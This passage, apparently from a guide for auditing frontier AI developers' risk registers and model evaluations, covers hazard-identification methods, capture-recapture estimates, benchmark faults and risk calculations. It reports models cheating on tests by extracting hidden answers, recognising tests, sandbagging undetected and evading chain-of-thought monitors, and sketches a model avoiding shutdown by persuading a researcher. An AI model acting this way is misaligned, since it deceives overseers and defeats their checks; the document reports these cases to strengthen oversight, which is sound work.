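| Fishbone method | Works backwards from a harmful event to its causes, under headings such as people, equipment and methods | Feedback loops, and causes outside the headings |
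| Scenario analysis | Combines a few driving forces into possible futures and looks for risks in each | Futures that depend on a force nobody chose |
| Open-ended red teaming | Lets people look for any way to make the system cause harm | Harm that takes more time, money or access than the testers have |

In the ransomware case, a HAZOP team would apply its guide words to the review of flagged conversations. From "no", the team might consider the filter stopping, and from "more", the filter flagging more conversations than the reviewers can read, which is close to what happened when managers moved reviewers to a product launch. But the team probably wouldn't think of a stolen copy of the model, because a thief's computer isn't part of the process under study.

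Koessler and Schuett looked at more than 100 techniques, mostly from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten for AI developers, including three for identifying risks. Of these three, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk classifications, and recommend scenario analysis and the fishbone method. Scenario analysis makes a team consider several futures, but there is little evidence that the scenarios come true, and the technique gives no guidance on choosing the forces that drive them. The fishbone method, which involves asking "why?", is quick and simple. For example, before testing a model that can act on its own, a team could ask how the model might avoid being shut down. It might persuade a researcher, or act during a change of shift when nobody is watching. However, the method may produce nothing new on a subject that people have thought about for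 years.

Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques do not include SWIFT, HAZOP or FMEA. They excluded many techniques designed for hardware because they doubted these would suit something as complex as AI. They left out red teaming because it is already part of information security, so its omission doesn't imply that they thought it useless.

They also excluded techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI developer then seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They said companies should reconsider this if employees came to oversee a dangerous system or its use. The reviewers in the ransomware case do such oversight, so a company in that situation can't use the 2023 selection to justify ignoring human error.

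### A second team

A stronger test is to have a second team identify the risks from scratch. The team receives a description of the model, its tools and its users, but not the risk register. The team should cover the same scope and include people with different backgrounds.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran such a comparison at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used SWIFT for two hours and found 61 risks. A matched group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT group's risks had a full match on the FMEA group's list, and another 11 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group gave the highest rating and marked for further analysis had a full match on the SWIFT list.

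The groups were small and new to the techniques, and they had different amounts of time, so the study can't show which technique is better. Nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, yet neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the service takes blood samples. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a team's belief that its list is complete.

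### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks neither team found. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals they catch again.

Suppose team A, the company's own staff, finds 30 risks. Team B finds 24, and 18 of these are also on team A's list. Together, the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different risks. Team B found 18 of team A's 30 risks, or 60%. If team B is equally good at finding all the other risks, its 24 risks are 60% of the total, so the total is 40:

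estimated total = (risks A found × risks B found) ÷ risks both found = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

There are therefore an estimated four risks that neither team found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 45. Potts and colleagues used the same method to estimate that the warfarin service had 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Both assumptions fail when the teams think alike. Suppose there are 60 risks and both teams consist of machine learning engineers, who readily notice 40 of the risks. Only someone who knows hospitals or criminal gangs would notice the other 20. The teams search the 40 independently and again find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The formula still gives a total of 40, because the 20 risks that neither team could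 see don't affect any of its inputs. It therefore implies that the teams missed four risks, when they actually missed 24.

If all 60 risks had been equally visible to two independent teams, lists of 30 and 24 would have shared about 12 risks. The engineers' similar background raised the overlap to 18, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. In the extreme case, if both teams copied the same list, everything on the shorter list would also be on the longer one, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing risks.

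Medical statisticians also face this problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that when the police in Norway hear of a death at work, the doctor who certifies it probably does too. Police and medical records therefore overlap more than they would by chance. Two lists alone can't reveal this dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. For inspections of software documents, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors. More teams help only if they differ, because four teams of similar engineers could miss the same 20 risks.

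If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high instead. When one concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on biological weapons, for example, they will find few of the same risks. Once the auditor has ruled this out, a high estimate is good evidence that the search was incomplete, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that it was thorough.

The result also depends on what counts as the same risk. A strict auditor who accepts only 15 matches gets a higher estimate of 48 risks, with nine missing, while a lenient one who accepts 20 gets 36, with two missing. The auditor should write down the matching rule first and have two people apply it separately. The teams also have to examine the same version of the system. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) makes this point about security flaws in computer code, which developers may add faster than anyone can remove them.

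The Good-Turing estimate is a related method for predicting how often a new kind of failure will appear in use. If 2,000 trial sessions produce six kinds of failure that each appear only once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. A developer who checks this figure repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks low may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this chance that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

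The basic method assumes that people will use the system after release much as they did in the trial sessions. An extension allows for a known difference, but nobody knows how a criminal group will use the system. The limit also covers only how often new failures occur, not how severe they are. At a million sessions a day, 0.3% is 3,000 sessions, and one of them could be a catastrophe.

### Tracing incidents and concerns

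The auditor can check the risk register against real incidents at the company or its competitors. For each incident, the auditor looks for an entry that describes that kind of event and checks its date. An entry from before the incident shows that the company foresaw the risk, while a later one shows only that it learned from the incident. If there is no entry, the company still hasn't identified the risk.

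Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at two English hospitals that had used FMEA to list what could go wrong with two antibiotics, and compared these lists with incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents reported over three years, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. Twenty-two incidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but the teams had considered staff giving the drug wrongly and overlooked the most commonly reported failure, which was not giving it. An AI developer might similarly list the errors its monitoring software could make and forget that someone might leave it switched off.

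Staff concerns can reveal risks before an incident happens. The auditor can take concerns from internal messages, confidential reports and exit interviews, and trace each one to a register entry or a recorded reason for leaving it out. Asking for comments on the finished register may work less well. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health professionals to comment on the teams' results, and three replied. One immediately pointed out that the teams had missed checks for allergies.

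Ziosi and colleagues note that many public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or most severe ones. A risk register that accounts for every known incident is therefore fairly weak evidence that the developer has identified the risks that matter.

### Common failures

**Fixed categories.** A company may look for risks only under the headings in its safety framework. The evidence is that most developers' published documents scored close to zero for commitments to search for unknown risks. Where this happens, the auditor will find workshop notes with the same headings as the framework and red-team instructions that name the harms to look for. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding open questions to checklists, though answering them takes more expertise. The auditor should ask when staff last added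 a risk that didn't fit any heading. If nobody can remember one, the company may not have looked for such risks.

**Assessing capabilities without considering tools, access or setting.** Ziosi and colleagues also inferred this failure from published frameworks, which focus mostly on models' capabilities and tendencies. Suppose the company in the ransomware case lets its coding model run programs and send email. The model is no more skilled than before, but it can now carry out an attack on a hospital instead of just writing the code. The auditor can pick a recent change in tools or access and check whether anyone updated the register. AI Frontiers recommends that developers analyse the whole system, including its unintended users and the paths to harm.

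A risk assessment can miss serious risks because its boundary is too narrow. In the warfarin study, both groups worked from a diagram of the tasks that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, which the diagram left out. An AI developer can make the same mistake by starting its risk register at public release and leaving out training, testing and internal use. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a test. The auditor can count the register entries for each stage of a model's life, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and ask the developer to explain any stage that has none. The handover to customers also needs attention, because Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list all the components and suppliers that a system depends on.

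**A developer may treat several agents as one.** In the ransomware case, the filter examines one conversation at a time. If four agents each write a harmless-looking part of the program, the filter may flag none of the parts. Signs of this failure include entries that refer only to "the model", tests with a single copy, and no mention of messages or files that agents can share. There are engineering reasons to expect this failure, but an auditor would need the developer's records to show that it had happened.

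**A copied register.** A developer might copy its risk register from the previous model instead of looking for risks again, though this is a possibility to check for and not an established fact about AI developers. Identical wording doesn't prove carelessness, because many risks carry over from one model to the next. Entries that mention the old model's name or a tool the company has withdrawn are more suspicious. The auditor can list three things that are new about the current model and search the register for each. If none of them led to a new entry or a note that staff had considered it, the company probably didn't repeat its search for risks.

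**Risks dropped for lack of a test.** In the warfarin study, the FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the technique, and it never reached the final list. OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable could exclude risks in a similar way. The auditor should compare the register with the company's list of model tests. If every risk has a test, the company may have chosen the risks to suit its tests. An untested risk should stay in the register, marked as untested, so that someone can still ask experts about it.

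### Short lists and justified exclusions

A developer may reply that a short list concentrates effort on the most serious risks, and that these are easy to miss in a register with hundreds of entries. This is a fair point, because staff have limited time and every entry needs an owner. A study of surgery described in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* gives it some support. Groups using SWIFT found 102 risks, and the top 20 recommendations were judged to cover about 75% of the total estimated risk.

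But those groups identified 102 risks before they decided what to do first. The 75% is a share of the risk they knew about, so it excludes any risks they had missed. A developer can likewise keep a long register of risks and then choose a short list of priorities from it. If it starts with the short list, nobody can tell whether it judged the other risks to be minor or never thought of them.

Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues that fall outside the scope and to review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. For each exclusion, the company should record the risk, the reason and evidence, who decided and when, and what would reopen the question. An adequate record could be as short as this invented one:

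> The head of product security excluded voice cloning for fraud on 14 March after checking that the model can't produce audio on the website or through the API. This decision should be reopened if any version gains audio output.

The auditor can check each part of this record using the release settings, which will show whether the model could produce audio in March, and the change log, which will show whether it gained the ability later. The 20 April note, "No test available", contains nothing about the risk itself that the auditor can check. It explains why the company couldn't measure cooperation between agents, but not why the committee could release the model without considering that risk.

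## Testing the evidence about what a model can do

Model evaluations provide the main evidence for many of the risks in a frontier developer's register. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. An auditor treats each result as a claim to check, because a score depends on the test and the testers as well as on the model.

### From the transcripts to the system card

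Suppose the system card in the ransomware case says, "The model cannot build working ransomware." The only evidence is a test in which the model failed all 20 attempts. The auditor starts with the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did, and checks each step from there to the published sentence. The findings below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Step | Record to check | What the auditor finds |
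|---|---|---|
| Version | Model identifiers in the test log and the release record | Staff tested a version from early March. The version released in April had six more weeks of training |
| Tools | Test settings | The model could write programs but not run them. The released version can do both |
| Attempts and computing power | Test settings, transcripts | The model got one attempt at each of 20 variants of the task, with a limit of 30 minutes. It was still making progress in nine of them when time ran out |
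| Exclusions | Runs started, compared with runs reported | Staff started 26 runs and dropped six as "technical errors". Two of the six had produced a working program |
| Scoring | Marking instructions, marked transcripts | The marking software accepted only a program with a particular file name, which the task never mentioned |
| Conclusion | Drafts of the system card, with their authors | The testers wrote "did not succeed in 20 attempts". A product manager changed this to "cannot" |

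Testers can legitimately drop a run if, for example, the test computer crashed before the model started, because that run contains no information about the model. But they should write the rule for exclusions before they see the results, and apply it to successes and failures alike. The auditor should count the runs from the computing logs, since the testers' spreadsheet may list only the runs they kept.

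The version gap is easy to create, because a company can keep training a model while its staff test it. The way frontier developers work suggests that this happens there, but only a company's own records can confirm it. Errors in test settings, however, are documented. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests after finding a misconfiguration. An auditor can use such a log to ask how staff found the error and whether they checked other tests for it.

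### Schuett's four reasons for doubt

A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from an evaluation even when all its records are in order. Schuett gives four reasons this may happen and suggests how an internal auditor could respond to each.

| Reason | Audit response |
|---|---|
| The developer didn't test for some capabilities | Examine how it chooses its evaluations, and ask industry bodies what other developers test |
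| Results from a laboratory may not carry over to the real world | Try to predict later evaluation results from an initial set |
| The people who test the model often built it, and want to release it | Oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations |
| Most tests record behaviour without its causes, so a model could deceive the testers | Test how able and how inclined the model is to deceive |

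Prediction is probably the weakest of these responses, because one set of evaluations may predict another even though both are equally unlike real use. Ziosi and colleagues note that real tasks often have vague goals and complex, interactive settings, and that few evaluations beyond basic red-teaming involve representative numbers of people. In the ransomware case, a more direct test would compare novices who have the model with novices who have only existing tools. Such studies are slow and expensive, and in some fields they create their own security risks.

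Some developers partly address the problem of testers having a stake in the release. Schuett mentions "assurance evaluations", in which a separate team uses prompts that the development team can't see. The auditor can check the access records to find out whether the development team had access to the prompts.

### What a run of failures proves

The company's claim that the model "cannot" build ransomware rests on 20 failures. Suppose the model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that auditors use for sampling a log. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

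highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14%, or one success in seven attempts. The true rate may be zero. But users will make far more attempts than the testers did, and even at a true rate of 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Attempts that give a user at least an even chance at that rate |
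|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 20 | 14% | 5 |
| 100 | 3% | 24 |
| 300 | 1% | 70 |

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If all 20 failed because the model lacked the same tool, they contain little more information than one attempt. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. The company tried 20 variants of the task once each, so the 14% is a limit on the average success rate for variants of that kind, and the model might still succeed every time at a variant nobody thought of.

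If the marking had been sound and staff had dropped no successful runs, the test would have supported a sentence like this invented one:

The March version did not build working ransomware in 20 attempts of up to 30 minutes each, during which it could not run programs. This result is consistent with a success rate of up to 14% under these conditions.

### Repeating the work

For a model evaluation, re-performance can take three forms.

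The auditor can rerun a sample of the tests with the original settings. Models don't give the same answer every time, so some difference is normal. If a model's true success rate is 60%, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by three or more successes about four times in ten. A much larger difference suggests some setting went unrecorded. Ziosi and colleagues report that results can be highly sensitive to small changes in prompt wording. If staff can't reconstruct the settings, nobody can reproduce the result, and the auditor should report that as a finding.

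The auditor can also **rescore** transcripts blind, by giving them to people who don't know the original marks or which model produced them. High agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. If 95 of 100 attempts failed, a marker who calls everything a failure will agree with the original marks 95% of the time and miss every success. The auditor should therefore include every recorded success and near miss, plus a random sample of the other failures.

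Marking suspect answers as incorrect can give a different score from rerunning the problems. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had solved some problems in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in unintended ways. For the model working as a single agent, Anthropic marked three more solutions as incorrect without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents, it found 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. By these figures, each problem is worth about 0.08 points, so marking all 11 as incorrect would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The differences are small, but the reruns show that a model may get an answer improperly even when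 it could have found it properly.

Finally, the auditor can **add elicitation effort** and see whether the result changes. This means giving the model better tools, more time, more attempts or clearer instructions, or using a version that doesn't refuse. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of published reports, reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber evaluations with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. It also reports that Google DeepMind's score on an evaluation of AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The critique acknowledges that these examples were chosen because they are bad cases, so they show that weak elicitation happens but not how often.

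How many attempts a test should realistically allow the model depends on the risk. A criminal can tell at once whether a program has locked the files on a test computer, so the best of ten attempts is a fair measure. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to grow a pathogen from a model's instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions are wrong, and may never learn which step was the problem. One attempt, or a few, would be closer to that person's situation.

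Nobody can prove that testing has revealed the most a model can do, because there is always another prompt to try. The auditor can instead check whether the developer has put in as much effort as a plausible attacker could. If the score rises from 10% to 25% and then stays near 27% through two more rounds of work, further effort of the same kind probably won't change the conclusion. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer should report it as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

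### Faulty and outgrown tests

More effort won't fix a test that marks correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write software. In each problem, a model has to fix a real fault in open-source software from a description, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI used the benchmark to track progress for its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the benchmark could affect safety decisions.

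OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

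The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models had failed them. It corresponds to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't examine. If those 82 were impossible to solve, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left only about 3 points for measuring improvement instead of the apparent 19.

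OpenAI also found a fault that raises scores. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or solutions, so they had probably seen them in training. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An auditor can't assume that the points models gained from memorised answers cancel out those they lost to faulty tests.

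At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. It later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by researchers confirmed faults in 200 of these, while human engineers found faults in 249. Tasks that passed the filter didn't get the deeper review, so the total could be higher. The best models had scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Some of those points may come from correct solutions that happened to pass a faulty test, but the benchmark also contains tests that accept incomplete work.

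Before relying on a benchmark, an auditor should ask domain experts to review a sample of its tasks, including tasks the model passed. Reviewing only failures will uncover tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. The auditor should also check for saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test can't show that a new model is safe, although it may have done so for a weaker one.

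### A result that depends on how cheating counts

The scoring rule determined the result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the test was near the upper limit of what it could measure. METR gives models software tasks and calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and arrived at three readings.

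| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated have drawbacks. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly, as in eight of Anthropic's 11 cases. Counting it as a success credits the model with software work it didn't do, although breaking into a hidden test is itself a skill that matters for cyber risk. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

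METR said that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. The conclusion may well be right, but an auditor should record what it was based on, because a reader might assume that it came from METR's own tests.

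The auditor can ask which scoring rule staff used and when they adopted it, then calculate the result under each reasonable alternative. If the model stays below the company's threshold under all of them, the choice of rule doesn't affect the conclusion. If it crosses the threshold under any of them, the people who approve the release need to know that before they decide.

### How much weight an outside test can bear

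METR had unusually good access, including to the final version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

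Evaluators may also have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. As with red-teaming, failing to find a dangerous ability in so little time would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

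Published reports often leave out information readers need to make this judgement. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. An auditor inside the company can fill these gaps by reading the contract, the access records and any draft the developer asked the evaluator to change.

Outsiders may soon be able to look at more of the original evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and many transcripts. This would be closer to an audit of evaluations than another outside test would be. However, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access and can ask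 for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says it will report which requests OpenAI declined.

### Models that recognise a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes an evaluation of its tendencies too favourable. It may also perform badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and this makes the result of a capability evaluation too low.

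Developers have reported more signs of such awareness in recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its answers would be graded, but judged that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

A count of the model's remarks about being tested covers only what it writes down. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being detected. These results come largely from cases where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do this, not that it usually does. Because of that ability, if a later model mentions tests less often,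 an auditor can't tell from the count alone whether it notices fewer tests or mentions fewer of those it notices.

One check is to compare the runs in which the model mentioned a test with the runs in which it didn't. If it misbehaves in, say, 1% of the runs that mention a test and 8% of the others, its awareness of being tested may be making it look safer than it is. Equal rates are only weak evidence that awareness has no effect, since the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

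Researchers can also suppress the patterns inside a model that are associated with recognising a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, notably cooperation with misuse. Anthropic gave two possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't settle which is true. The model might be more likely to assist misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. Or reasoning about whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also reason this way in real conditions.

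A third approach is to make the test more like ordinary work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor raised roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests built from real tasks are harder for a model to recognise than invented scenarios. But a simulation can still differ from real use in ways a model might notice, and the count includes only behaviour that the monitor flags.

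Researchers differ on how serious the problem already is. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen, of Redwood Research, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. The two views are compatible, because a model can recognise tests without pursuing a long-term plan. Still, Mallen's evidence is about current models, and Selsam worries that such evidence is becoming harder to obtain.

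METR considers GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported bad behaviour. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A clean result could therefore come from a safer model or from one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. To tell them apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of how the model behaved in internal use. The auditor should also find out whether the developer trained the model against its chain of thought, which could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't provide this assurance, which requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

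### From the results to the conclusion

Last, the auditor checks whether the results support the company's published claim. The critique of published reports on models released in 2025 found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety.

OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biological evaluations, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. OpenAI didn't say what result would have put the model over the threshold. Google DeepMind shared the results of six multiple-choice evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but a less capable model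 can still be dangerous.

The critique covers only published documents, and its author acknowledges that some unexplained choices may be justified. None of the three companies seems to have replied to it directly, although OpenAI's later audits of the coding benchmarks address the wider concern about faulty evaluations. A company may have security reasons for withholding details of a biological test, but those reasons don't apply to an auditor with suitable clearance, who can ask to see the full argument.

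The auditor should check when the company set its pass mark. According to the critique, Anthropic had called one biological evaluation saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported only that they scored below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier judgement. This doesn't prove that anyone moved a pass mark to suit a result. To test for that, the auditor compares the date of the document that sets the mark with the date of the first result, including results from trial runs. If the mark came later, the auditor should ask who proposed it and what score they had seen. Sometimes staff have a good reason for the change, such as finding a fault in the test, but they should then apply the correction to earlier models as well.

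A report may also present a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is no danger, as in the ransomware case, where "did not succeed" became "cannot". OpenAI avoided this mistake in a clarification it added to the Astra system card six days after publication, which says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The auditor can test any reassuring sentence by asking what the evaluation would probably have shown if the model were dangerous. A dangerous model would probably also have failed all 20 attempts if it couldn't run its programs, had half an hour and was marked by faulty software. The result gives the company almost no reason to believe its model is safe, and the analysts who estimate the likelihood of an attack shouldn't treat it as a success rate of zero.

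## Testing estimates of likelihood and severity

An evaluation measures what a model did in a test. To turn that result into a risk estimate, analysts have to estimate how often people will try to cause harm with the model, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. A company may decide whether to release a model without making these estimates, so the auditor must first check whether they exist.

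### Looking for an estimate

The auditor can ask the analysts how many additional attacks they expect in a year if the company releases the model, and how bad these would be. If they reply that the model scored below the capability threshold, they have no estimate. Other signs that an estimate is missing are a "likelihood" column that contains test scores, or ratings of "low" and "high" that nobody has defined.

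In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the five included any provision for estimating the probability of harm. Collman and colleagues want a framework to point to a process that estimates the risk from known and unknown causes, before and after mitigation. They don't expect the framework to contain the estimates themselves, because these change.

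The three reviewers are not neutral, since they believe that building superintelligent AI with current knowledge would probably end in disaster, but anyone can check their finding against the documents. The companies have had time to revise their frameworks since, so the auditor has to look at current internal records before reporting that a company has no estimate.

### What an estimate contains

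A usable estimate starts with a scenario that names who causes the harm, how and to whom. It then sets out the steps that lead to the harm, and gives a probability and a severity, each with a range and a source. For the ransomware case, it might look like this (all the figures are inventions):

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 200 | 100 to 400 | Reports by police and security companies |
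| Share that succeed without the model | 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Records of past attacks |
| Share that succeed with the model | 3.5% | 1.5% to 8% | Model tests and six experts |
| Days of interrupted care per attack | 10 | 2 to 60 | Hospitals' incident reports |

The best estimates again give 200 × (3.5% − 1%) = 5 additional attacks a year, which would mean 50 additional days of interrupted care.

### Checking the calculation and its inputs

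The auditor begins by recomputing the result from the written description, without copying the company's formulas. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites audits that found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets in everyday use. It also describes how NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Recomputing catches this kind of slip, but a correct calculation can still rest on a bad assumption.

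Next, the auditor traces each input to its source and checks that the source measured what the estimate needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to find good data on cybercrime. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and sources can give widely different values for the same statistic. If the figure of 200 groups came from a report that counted only successful attacks, it would be far too low for the number of groups that attempt them.

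The auditor then varies one input at a time across its range, to find out which inputs drive the result.

| Input varied | Additional attacks at the low end | Additional attacks at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try (100 to 400) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Success without the model (0.5% to 1.5%) | 6 | 4 |
| Success with the model (1.5% to 8%) | 1 | 14 |

The success rate with the model matters most, so the auditor should spend the most time on the evidence for it. The system card claims that the model "cannot" build ransomware, but the 20 failures behind that claim are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, even before allowing for the faults in the test. A 14% rate would mean 26 additional attacks a year, whereas an analyst who believed the claim would have entered 0% and found none.

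Varying one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. To see this, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible results instead of a single number. The auditor should check whether the simulation treats inputs as independent when they actually move together. For example, a model that raises the success rate may also attract more groups.

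### Steps that depend on one another

Many scenarios require an attacker to complete several steps, and analysts multiply the chances of completing each one. Suppose the company also considers an attack that damages a water utility's pumps, and that half of attackers get into the office network, 20% get from there into the network that controls the pumps, 10% take control of the pumps and 5% stay hidden long enough to do damage.

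0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005

By this calculation, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. But multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier steps also passes that step. The experts may instead have estimated an average attacker's chance at each step.

Suppose one attacker in five is a professional, and only professionals pass the second step. At the third step, professionals have a 30% chance and the others would have 5%, which averages 10%. At the fourth, the chances are 20% and 1.25%, which average 5%. The experts were therefore right about the average attacker. But only professionals ever reach the third step, so the correct calculation is:

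0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006

The second result is twelve times the first. With 200 attempts a year, that is the difference between one successful attack every ten years and more than one a year.

Assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. An attacker might have two ways to get in, each with a 30% chance of working. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51% (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3). If both rely on the same software flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 30%.

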